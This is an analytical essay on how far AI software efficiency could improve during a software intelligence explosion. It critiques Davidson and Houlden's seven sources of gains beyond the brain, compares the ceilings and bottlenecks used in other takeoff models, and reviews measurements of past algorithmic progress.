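*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also starts from GPT-6 at 10^29 FLOP and estimates that people learn about 100,000 times more efficiently. It adds that progress could stall before reaching that level. A factor of 100,000 is about 17 doublings, so if progress were equally likely to stall after any number of them, software efficiency would double about eight times on average. These three estimates share most of their inputs, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

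ASARA's training run may be much smaller than either assumption. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If ASARA took 10^26 FLOP to train, about five times as much, the gap to the brain would be 2 OOMs, or between 0 and 4 across Carlsmith's range. Adding Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain would give a total of 4 to 14 OOMs instead of 6 to 16.

With the smaller training run, software would already have covered two more of the OOMs below the ceiling by the time ASARA arrived. The ceiling itself would not change, because the method fixes it relative to the brain. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is not necessarily within 2 OOMs of the brain, since today's models do not yet match human researchers across the whole of AI research. For a version of their simulation that starts from 2025 software instead of ASARA, Davidson and Houlden add 3 OOMs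 to the distance to the ceiling.

### Seven gains beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden then list ways a learner could be more efficient than a person. Three concern the data people learn from, three concern how the brain works, and one concerns how people work together.

| Source of the gain | Range | OOMs | Reason for expecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | 10–100,000× | 1–5 | People die long before they have seen as much data as a brain of that size could use |
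| More relevant data | 3–10× | 0.5–1 | An AI researcher spends only part of life learning things that help with AI research |
| Better data | 3–300× | 0.5–2.5 | Even good teaching is far from the best possible, and AI could prepare better material |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3–100× | 0.5–2 | Signals in the brain are slow, and each synapse adjusts using only local information |
| Human variation | 3–10× | 0.5–1 | People differ widely in ability, so the typical brain is not the best possible one |
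| A better learning algorithm | 3–30× | 0.5–1.5 | Evolution searches blindly and often settles for poor designs |
| Better coordination | 3–10× | 0.5–1 | People have to share what they know through language |

The gain from more training data is by far the largest, and Davidson and Houlden estimate it by applying a scaling law for language models to the brain. They use simple arithmetic for two of the smaller gains. Someone who studies for eight hours a day uses a third of the time available to a machine, so the range for relevant data starts at a factor of three. Time spent on subjects like poetry and history raises the estimate. For human variation, they estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is worth about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would take a little over three doublings, or a factor of ten.

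The IQ calculation extrapolates to a difference of a hundred points, which is nearly seven standard deviations and far outside the range in which psychologists can compare people. The conversion between computation and IQ may not hold that far out. Davidson and Houlden reason that an engineer could combine all the helpful genetic variants found in different people and then make further changes of the same kind.

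The range for biological constraints combines several differences between brains and computers. Brain signals travel through three-dimensional tissue at limited speed. A brain also can't reuse the same connection strengths in different places, whereas a Transformer applies the same weights to every word of a passage, so it can use what it learns about a word in one position in every other position. A synapse changes only in response to what happens near it, while gradient descent can adjust every weight in a network according to its effect on the final answer. Other differences favour the brain. Evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, while a software intelligence explosion has to use existing chips, which have their own constraints, especially in how quickly they can read from memory.

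For the learning algorithm, Davidson and Houlden give the example of a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it began. No engineer would design it that way, and evolution may have left similar inefficiencies in how brains learn. A program could also be far longer than the genome and contain knowledge that its designers wrote in. The giraffe nerve is good evidence that evolution makes mistakes, but it doesn't show how much such mistakes reduce the efficiency of learning.

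Coordination doesn't quite belong on the list, because it doesn't improve training efficiency, which is what Davidson and Houlden set out to estimate. If copies of an AI system could exchange their internal states directly, a large team of them might achieve much more, but each copy would still need as much training as before. Coordination does count in Davidson and Houlden's broad measure of software, because a better-coordinated team does more research on the same chips.

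### Adding up the gains

Multiplying the lower ends of the seven ranges gives 10 × 3^6, or 7,290, which is just under 4 OOMs. Multiplying the upper ends gives 9 × 10^13, or about 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden considered 14 OOMs extremely high and thought they might have counted some gains twice, so they lowered the upper estimate to 10 OOMs.

The first version of the paper gave the upper total as 12 OOMs. On LessWrong, Lukas Finnveden added up the ranges and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum but left the cap at 10. This raised the allowance for double counting from 2 OOMs to 4 without any new argument about how much the gains overlap, which suggests that the cap reflects a general sense of what is plausible. Finnveden did not find 14 so extreme as a limit for arbitrarily advanced technology. He also noted that the paper describes the gain from relevant data as "at least" 3 to 10 times, so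 the upper end of that range might be too low. Davidson later reran the simulation with a higher cap, which mainly made the most extreme outcomes more likely.

Some double counting is likely. If people differ in ability partly because some brains learn better than others, a better learning algorithm would include much of the gain from human variation. Removing the biological constraints would also improve the learning algorithm, and choosing only relevant material is one way of providing better data. If the ranges for biological constraints and better data already cover human variation, the learning algorithm and relevant data, dropping those three rows changes the total from 4–14 OOMs to 2.5–10.5. The new top is close to Davidson and Houlden's cap. They adjusted only the top, although overlap would affect both ends.

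The two halves of the estimate can also overlap. Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that the brain's abilities might need fewer than 10^13 FLOP per second include limits on its energy, size and genome, and the fact that evolution can't redesign it from scratch. A forecaster who chooses a low brain figure for these reasons has already counted part of the gain from escaping biological constraints.

If the gains do not overlap, adding the ends of the ranges exaggerates the spread, because all seven gains are unlikely to be at their highest or lowest together. If each range is correct, every OOM within it is equally likely, and the gains are independent, the total would average 9 OOMs and fall between about 6.7 and 11.3 nine times out of ten. It would exceed the cap of 10 about a quarter of the time. The middle of Davidson and Houlden's range is 7 OOMs, a hundred times lower than this average,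 so their cap changes the typical case as well as the extremes.

The gains from having more data, more relevant data and better data are hard to treat as independent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a brain would make the best use of its computation with about 10,000 times as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, equivalent to 300,000 years of experience. There may be enough text for this. Davidson and Houlden count about 10^9 pieces of data in a lifetime, so the brain would need about 10^13, and Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 5 × 10^14 words. But most of that text is neither relevant to AI research nor good teaching material, so a developer would have to choose between having much less data and losing much of the gain from quality. To get the full benefit of all three, AI systems would have to produce an enormous amount of excellent new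 material, which would also take computation.

A learner that needs less data would make some of these gains unnecessary. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that AI researchers will invent a learning method that needs as few examples of a task as a person does, or perhaps fewer. This would help greatly where examples are scarce. However, the table's gain from more training data comes from learning from far more data than any person sees. Software might take either approach, depending on the task, but a single learner can't take both at once.

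The sum also mixes upward and downward gains. Davidson and Houlden present their ceiling as upward, but the gap between ASARA and the brain is a downward gain, since it is a difference in the computation needed to reach the same ability. The gain from more training data is also downward, since they describe it as reaching the brain's performance with 4 to 5 OOMs less computation. Adding these figures to an upward ceiling assumes that a method 10,000 times more efficient at the human level would keep the same advantage far above it, but the advantage might shrink or grow.

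### Do the ranges have any basis?

The LessWrong critic who asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth 3 to 30 times, rather than three million, made the same complaint about data quality. The critic asked why, if better teaching might be worth 300 times, it might not be worth 3,000, or any other number that physics allows. The critic found nothing in the paper that ruled out such figures or made them less likely, and worried that readers would take the simulation and its equations as a sign that the inputs were well supported.

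Davidson said he got his numbers by interviewing people about ways in which learning could become more efficient than the brain, asking them how large each gain might be, and having others review the results. He added the entry for a better learning algorithm after a reviewer pointed out that there could be further fundamental improvements. He thought that leaving it out would bias the total downwards, so it became a catch-all for everything not covered elsewhere. This makes its narrow range especially hard to defend, because gains that nobody has thought of are the least likely to fit within a factor of 30.

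He argued that the paper did contain evidence about how large an explosion could be. He said that 10 OOMs is already a lot, more than the total efficiency gains in many areas of technology and comparable to those in computing hardware. He also cited his point about r falling below 1, which concerns how far progress would get before it slowed and does not locate the ceiling. He pointed as well to the estimated gap between ASARA and the brain, and to three of the seven gains whose numbers readers can roughly trace: more data, more relevant data and human variation. He called the figures for the others "particularly untrustworthy", but thought they still carried some information. The interviews found several large improvements on the brain, when they might have found none.

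The interviews support the claim that AI software could be more efficient than the brain, since several people named specific ways in which brains fall short. They are much weaker evidence about how much more efficient it could be. An expert who knows that synapses learn only from local signals has no obvious way to tell whether this makes the brain 3, 100 or 10,000 times less efficient.

The historical comparison is more direct evidence for a limit on the total, but it is only weak evidence. Finnveden replied that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, but admitted he had picked a favourable example. Davidson answered that transistors began far behind what evolution had produced, whereas the gains in the table start from the brain. He then calculated that the brain's energy efficiency is about 6 OOMs below the Landauer limit. If evolution fell that far short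 in energy use, a shortfall of 10 or 14 OOMs in learning would not be absurd, but nothing connects the two quantities.

Davidson conceded that he had probably understated the uncertainty and added warnings to the paper. One was that the gains from biological constraints and a better learning algorithm could plausibly exceed the upper ends of their ranges. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate.

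The three gains that Davidson and Houlden derive from some calculation contribute 2 to 7 OOMs, and the four that rest on judgement alone contribute another 2 to 7. Counting only the first group, and keeping their 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and the brain, would put the ceiling 4 to 13 OOMs above ASARA. Without the scaling law behind the gain from more data, that range would fall to 3 to 8 OOMs. If a better learning algorithm could give a gain of three million times instead of 30, the upper end of the sum of all seven gains would rise by 5 OOMs, to 19 above the brain and 25 above ASARA.

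## What ceilings do other takeoff models use?

Davidson and Houlden put a ceiling on software efficiency. Other forecasters cap other quantities, such as the computation a training run will need, the speed of research, or the quality of an AI system's scientific judgement. Several end their forecasts at a milestone that comes before a ceiling would matter much.

### Cotra's caps

The earliest of these figures, from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), are also low. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in six ways, each based on a different comparison with biology, or anchor. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and the evolution anchor starts from the computation performed by all the brains in our evolutionary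 history. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

The other three anchors assume a neural network that performs about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times Cotra's central figure for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. They differ in how much experience the network needs for each lesson. A model learning grammatical English can get feedback on every word, but one acquiring abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations might need years of experience for a single lesson. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so changing this assumption alone moves the median requirement from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

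Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve each requirement every few years until the total reduction reached a fixed limit. The last column shows when it would reach that limit if the halving continued at a steady pace from 2020.

| Anchor | Median need with 2020 software (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Room to improve (OOMs) | Median need by 2100 (FLOP) | Year the room runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
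| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 | 2 | 10^26 | 2043 |
| Neural network, short lessons | 10^31 | 3 | 2 | 3 × 10^29 | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 | 3 | 3 × 10^30 | 2050 |
| Neural network, medium lessons | 3 × 10^34 | 2 | 3 | 3 × 10^31 | 2040 |
| Neural network, long lessons | 10^38 | 2 | 4 | 10^34 | 2047 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 | 5 | 10^36 | 2053 |

Without caps, halving at these rates would cut the requirements by 7 to 12 OOMs by 2100. The requirements for 2100 therefore depend on the caps and hardly at all on the halving times.

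The evidence behind the caps is thin. Cotra relied mainly on Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is 1.6 OOMs, nearly as much as the lifetime anchor allows in eighty years. Cotra expected slower progress on transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but can't yet measure progress towards a system nobody has built. This is a fair reason to assume a longer halving time, but it doesn't show that progress would stop after two OOMs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Cotra acknowledged having done very little research on algorithmic progress.

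The caps also apply only to gradual improvement. Cotra treated breakthroughs, which turn an impossibly large training run into a feasible one, as a separate kind of progress.

### Davidson's 2023 model and GATE

Davidson extended Cotra's framework in the takeoff model that Open Philanthropy published in 2023. He kept Cotra's estimates of the computation needed, with a median of 10^36 FLOP for 2020 software, and added the effect of AI that automates part of the research. His target was AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially every cognitive task as well as a human professional. He estimated that AGI needs about 4 OOMs more effective compute than AI that can do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value. In the simulation, better software, cheaper chips and more spending together produce that increase in a median of three years.

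The main forecast ends at AGI, so a software ceiling affects it only if software reaches the ceiling before then. That could happen with a ceiling as low as Cotra's. Suppose AGI needs 10^36 FLOP with 2020 software and the largest training run reaches 10^30 FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI thought chip supply would allow by 2030. Software efficiency would then have to improve by six OOMs, more than Cotra allowed for any anchor. If it could improve by only four, developers would have to wait until they could do a training run of 10^32 FLOP.

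Davidson also guessed that AI would go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year. He reasoned that AGI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold, and that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort meant ten times the progress, efficiency would double ten times in that year, a gain of about three OOMs. His guess therefore requires a ceiling at least three OOMs above AGI.

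Epoch AI's GATE model of 2025 takes a similar approach. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares it with Davidson's model. Both models base their estimates of the computation needed for AGI on the brain, as Cotra did. Both also split AI research into many tasks, which AI automates as effective compute grows. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. Davidson's model originally gave a date around 2040. With newer data on chips and software, both of which improved faster than he expected, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

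The AI Futures Project also notes that neither team claims to model well what happens after AI has fully automated research. A software ceiling matters most at that stage, so the results each team endorses are poor evidence about where the ceiling lies.

### AI 2027 and the maximum speed of progress

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI takeoff, in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote its takeoff forecast, which Davidson and Houlden say uses a different methodology from their own. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed milestones from a superhuman coder to superintelligence and estimated how long human researchers alone would take to get from each to the next. They then simulated how much AI would shorten each stage.

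With their median settings, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take a finite total time. Starting from no speed-up, a hundredfold speed-up takes about seven doublings and 92% of that total, and a millionfold speed-up takes twenty doublings and 99.9%. A ceiling at either level would barely change the dates.

The most advanced AI in the scenario speeds up AI research a millionfold. Forethought put the theoretical limit on the speed of AI progress at about 100 times the recent pace. One reader of both drafts thought a million was implausibly high and asked why the two groups differed.

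The figures use different baselines. Forethought compares future progress with progress in recent years, while the AI 2027 figure compares AI researchers with human researchers who face the same problems. Those problems get harder as software improves, which β in the law of motion describes. Davidson and Houlden's median values imply a β of 0.5, so after eight OOMs of software progress, today's researchers would advance at a ten-thousandth of their present pace. AI a million times as fast as those researchers would then progress at 100 times today's pace, which is Forethought's limit. After only four OOMs, the same AI would progress at 10,000 times today's pace, which would exceed that limit.

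Neither figure is a limit on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has recently risen about tenfold a year. At 100 times that pace, it would rise by 12 orders of magnitude in about six weeks.

### A limit on research taste

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 method with the AI Futures Model, which sets an upper limit on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The modellers expect improvements in taste to be the main cause of a software intelligence explosion, if one happens.

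The modellers base their scale for taste on differences between people. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7, so each of that person's experiments is worth 3.7 times as much. Every tenfold gain in effective compute moves AI up by the same number of standard deviations, and near the human range each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The modellers define a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median. If each standard deviation kept multiplying taste by the same factor, that AI's taste would be 3.7^3, or about 51.

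Taste then enters the law of motion as part of research effort. With median settings, taste rises as effective compute to the power 0.248, while β is 0.315. Problems therefore get harder slightly faster than taste improves, and if only taste were improving, each doubling of the speed-up would take about 20% longer than the last. The modellers are very uncertain about these values. In 38% of their simulations, the doublings get shorter, and progress accelerates until AI approaches what they call the limits of intelligence.

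The limit weakens the link between skill and taste far above the human range, where each further standard deviation of skill adds proportionally less taste, until taste levels off. In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one reader doubted the link even before any limit applies, since nobody knows whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times better. The modellers had 12 survey responses, which suggested that each standard deviation adds about as much among top researchers as across the upper half of the field. Twelve responses are weak evidence even about humans, and they don't help locate a limit beyond the human range.

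If taste stops improving, the same AI researchers on the same chips can still find software improvements, but more and more slowly, so a taste limit is not a software ceiling. Comparing the two requires converting the taste limit into effective compute. With the median exponent, a tenfold gain in effective compute multiplies taste by about 1.8, so going from the best human's 3.7 to 51 takes about 4.6 OOMs. On fixed hardware, all of that gain would have to come from software. If the software ceiling were lower, AI would not become a superintelligent researcher without more chips.

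### Bottlenecks instead of a ceiling

The AI Futures Model also limits how much faster coding can speed up research, because researchers need computation for their experiments as well as someone to program them. The model combines the two as follows, where X is the rate of experimentation, C is the computation for experiments and L is coding labour, with each input set to 1 at its present level and adjusted for diminishing returns:

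X = [α · C^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α (alpha) reflects how much experimentation depends on computation, and ρ (rho) reflects how easily one input can replace the other. The modellers' median for ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as coding labour grows, and X levels off at C × α^(1/ρ). For example, if α is 0.5 and ρ is at its median, unlimited coding labour makes experimentation about 87 times faster. The modellers' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times.

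Ege Erdil, who studied the limits of current chips with Ho, made a stronger argument of this kind with Matthew Barnett in 2025. They expected a software explosion to fade after about one OOM, because AI researchers would run short of other research inputs, especially computation for experiments. Their figure estimates where progress would stall rather than a software ceiling, since they did not appeal to any ultimate limit.

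The AI Futures Model's values help show how tight the bottleneck would have to be. Suppose AI suddenly boosts research, and a shortage of computation keeps research effort constant afterwards. Software's growth rate then falls as problems get harder. If β is 0.315, a twofold boost wears off after about one OOM of software progress, and a 201-fold boost after about seven. Erdil and Barnett's forecast thus corresponds to the low end of the modellers' range. Better research taste would prolong the boost in both cases.

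Eth and Davidson consider two bottlenecks, the computation that experiments need and the time that training runs take. Forethought argues that better software eases both, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and a developer can use part of each gain to shorten training runs.

The disagreement is mostly about whether experiments need less compute as software improves. They do if researchers can answer their questions with small models, but the compute needed hardly falls if researchers must test each idea at the scale of the best current system and developers keep using their gains to build more capable systems.

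Some evidence favours Forethought's view. The AI Futures Project's estimates of the bottleneck concern what human researchers would gain from more labour or computation. A reader pointed out that superhuman researchers might learn to get the same information from experiments that use less computation. Lifland also expects AI developers with vast amounts of labour to move towards research that needs less computation. For this and other reasons, he raised his probability that AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year, but only from 26% to 30%. Nobody has measured how much computation a superhuman researcher could save, so Erdil and Barnett could still be right.

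### Which figures can be compared

| Model or forecast | Quantity limited | Value | Source of the value | How the limit works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Fall in the computation needed for training, from 2020 | 2–5 OOMs | Judgement, with little research | Halving stops when the room runs out |
| Open Philanthropy and GATE | None for the main forecast, which ends at AGI | 10^36 FLOP needed with 2020 software, in Davidson's model | Comparisons with biology | AGI is an end point for the forecast, not a limit on software |
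| AI 2027 | Speed-up over human researchers | 1,000,000× | The scenario's authors | The forecast ends at superintelligence |
| Forethought | Speed of progress relative to recent years | 100× | Forethought's estimate of a theoretical limit | Progress cannot exceed this speed |
| Davidson and Houlden | Software efficiency above ASARA | 6–16 OOMs | Human learning plus guessed gains | r falls to zero near the ceiling |
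| AI Futures Model, taste | Value of each experiment an AI chooses | Above the human range | Extrapolation from human researchers | Extra skill adds less and less taste |
| AI Futures Model, coding | Speed-up from unlimited coding labour | 2–201× | The modellers' estimates | Experiments still need computation |
| Erdil and Barnett | Software progress before an explosion fades | About 1 OOM | Argument about bottlenecks | Research runs short of other inputs |

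Cotra's caps are the easiest to compare with Davidson and Houlden's ceiling, because both imply an amount of computation for training a system of roughly human ability. Cotra's lowest median for 2100 is 10^26 FLOP. If the best software is 4 to 10 OOMs more efficient than a person who learns with 10^24 FLOP, it needs 10^14 to 10^20 FLOP, at least six OOMs less than Cotra's figure.

Cotra's figure can't be an ultimate limit, since by the usual estimate a person already learns with a hundred times less compute. It makes more sense as a guess about how far gradual improvement would take neural networks in eighty years, though it looks low even for that. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. In most of its simulations, AI efficiency still rises by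 3 to 7 orders of magnitude by 2035.

Erdil and Barnett expect one OOM of software gains, while Davidson and Houlden give a range of 6 to 16 OOMs. The estimates are compatible because software could have ten OOMs of room left even if researchers on fixed hardware stop making progress after one.

Comparing the speed-ups with either estimate requires a value for β, and the result depends heavily on that value. A 201-fold boost wears off after about 7.3 OOMs of software progress if β is 0.315, as in the AI Futures Model, but after 4.6 if β is 0.5, as Davidson and Houlden's medians imply.

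## What can past algorithmic progress reveal about the ceiling?

Past measurements of AI software progress give a minimum for how much room for improvement there was at the start of the period measured. If efficiency rose a thousandfold, the ceiling must have been at least three OOMs above the starting point. Estimating how much room is left is much harder. One reason is that most measurements are of downward gains, while the published ceilings are for upward gains. Another is that growth can look the same for a long time whether its limit is near or far.

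### Measured rates

Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI measured a 44-fold fall in the computation needed to match AlexNet, which amounts to a halving about every 16 months. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated a halving time of nine months for image classifiers in general. They fitted a statistical model to classifiers of many sizes and accuracies to separate the effects of computation, data and algorithms. Over seven years, a nine-month halving time gives a gain of about 650-fold, 15 times what Hernandez and Brown found.

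Davidson and Houlden suggest a reason for the gap. Hernandez and Brown held accuracy fixed, so the training runs they compared became smaller over time. The classifiers in Epoch AI's data became larger, which let their designers look for algorithms that only work at sizes nobody had tried before.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used results from hundreds of language models to estimate that the computation needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Its main model assumed that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. The researchers also tried letting algorithms change the exponents of the scaling law, but left this out because the effect looked negligible.

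Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small Transformers, swapping out one modern component at a time, and measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same error. For most components, the increase was less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, but the measured advantage with all the components together was only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (in which each token uses only part of the network) brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

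They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a loose error target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. When they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training runs, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers improved efficiency 352-fold. Adopting Chinchilla's balance between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

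The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest Transformers had about 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the multipliers are sensitive to the slope they fitted for LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might also have closed some of the gap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post, concludes from the study that developers had the details of the Transformer about right from the start, apart from the one mistake that Chinchilla corrected. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many techniques in recent Chinese models that the study never tested, including new optimisers and finer-grained mixtures of experts. This is a good objection to using the study as a guide to progress since 2023, when its coverage stops.

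Much of the recent gain at small scale seems to come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection, and trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because prediction error isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Newer data cut the computation needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years.

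For more capable models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. The method resembles the way exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that capability C depends on training computation F as

C = k · ln F + b

where k is the value of extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a single training recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The estimate is loose, since the three families give central values of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

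| Study | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers that match AlexNet | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers of all sizes | 2.5× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models of all sizes | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 2012 and 2023 methods | Under 1.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | The same at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1× |
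| Patel and Han | 2019 and 2025 methods and data at 10^19 FLOP | 1.9× |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the frontier of capability | 6× (1–50×) |

These rates are already hard to reconcile with the lowest published ceilings. Cotra capped improvement after 2020 at 2 orders of magnitude on the lifetime anchor, which software would reach in four and a half years at 2.8-fold a year, or in two and a half years at sixfold a year. Cotra's caps were for transformative AI, on which progress might be slower than on benchmarks. But existing systems may already have passed this cap, which makes it a poor estimate of how far methods can improve by 2100.

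If software improved sixfold a year, it would take about eight years to gain 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and about 21 years to gain 16. Nobody has observed a gain that large in AI, so past progress can't confirm Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 OOMs.

### Upward gains

Hernandez and Brown's figure is a downward gain, since it measures how much less compute it took to match a 2012 system. Epoch AI also found a downward gain for GPT-2, whose performance took about 2 OOMs less compute to match within three years. It did not confidently find a much larger gain at any level of ability. Davidson and Houlden cite this as a reason to doubt that the ceiling is 6 to 16 OOMs away. After Finnveden pointed out that the gain was downward, Davidson agreed that it was weaker evidence against a high ceiling than he had thought.

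Developers have little reason to keep cutting the cost of GPT-2, but the cost of matching recent abilities can fall very quickly. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, another LessWrong post, argues that the computation needed to match a recent model falls 60-fold a year. One commenter found it plausible that the cost of reaching several benchmark scores fell 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought these figures overstated algorithmic progress. Distillation also helps developers catch up.

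An upward measurement would hold computation fixed and record the gain in capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone add about 0.3 capability units a year, against 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. This fits Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software has supplied about half of recent progress. But Ho and colleagues derived their sixfold saving from the same figure (0.297), and they assumed that k is the same at every scale, which they had too little data to check.

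Anthropic released better evidence on 4 December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported the prediction error of the company's models over time. In a companion statement, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that much of the recent growth in capabilities came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026, in Chinese).

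A rough estimate of software's contribution can start from GPT-4, from 2023, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. These Claude models used at most five times as much computation, which adds at most 0.27 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. A model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must be stronger than GPT-5, which is 1.05 above GPT-4. Software therefore contributed at least 0.78, equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computation, or 2 OOMs in roughly three years. With the lowest or highest k from the Llama families instead of the average, the estimate ranges from 40-fold to 1,300-fold.

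A controlled experiment would do better. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson proposed training a model today with the computation that GPT-3 used, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and measuring its performance. The scaling laws of GPT-3's time would then show how much computation the old methods would have needed to match it. The upward gain is that amount divided by 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The conversion in the last step is very sensitive to the exponent used. In a typical scaling law, the part of a model's error that training can remove falls in proportion to computation raised to a small negative power. Gundlach and colleagues measured that power as −0.093 for their Transformers. If today's methods halved the removable error at GPT-3's scale, the old methods would have needed 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much computation to match them. The Chinchilla researchers, using different text and a different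 way of splitting it into tokens, measured −0.154, which reduces the figure to about 90 times. Researchers would also have to allow for the flaw in the 2020 scaling law, which recommended too little data for large models. Prediction error would also miss gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, because, as Kaplan notes, the error measure does not depend on that stage.

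Developers could make the same comparison every year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the gain looks like 3.3-fold. But part of that gain exists only because the company had more computation in 2026. To measure the gain at fixed computation, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress often enough for the difference between the two measures to be small, and asks them to publish the data.

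Some algorithms help more at larger scales, so a gain measured at GPT-2's scale understates what the same algorithms would give a developer with 10^26 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software improved perhaps 20-fold for training runs of 10^16 FLOP and 3,360-fold for runs of 10^22. But a developer with fixed hardware couldn't count on reaching the scale at which some algorithms become useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms increase capability only up to a level set by the available training computation. Automated researchers might then find much better algorithms and be unable to use them. The paper also gives a more optimistic interpretation, in which researchers found algorithms suited to large scales because computation was growing, and might have looked for different ones if hardware had been fixed.

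### Chess, solvers and 113 families of algorithms

Other kinds of software have longer records of progress, and in chess it is usually measured as the playing strength gained in the same thinking time. Stockfish's developers estimate this gain in rating points for each change to the engine. Epoch AI converted those points into the extra thinking time that would have had the same effect. AI researchers could make a similar conversion if they had a reliable scaling law for ability.

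For decades, chess engines judged positions mainly with rules that programmers had written and tuned. In 2020, Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge them. In matches against its predecessor, the new version won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. The engine had been improving steadily with hand-written rules, but that progress did not indicate how much a different method would add.

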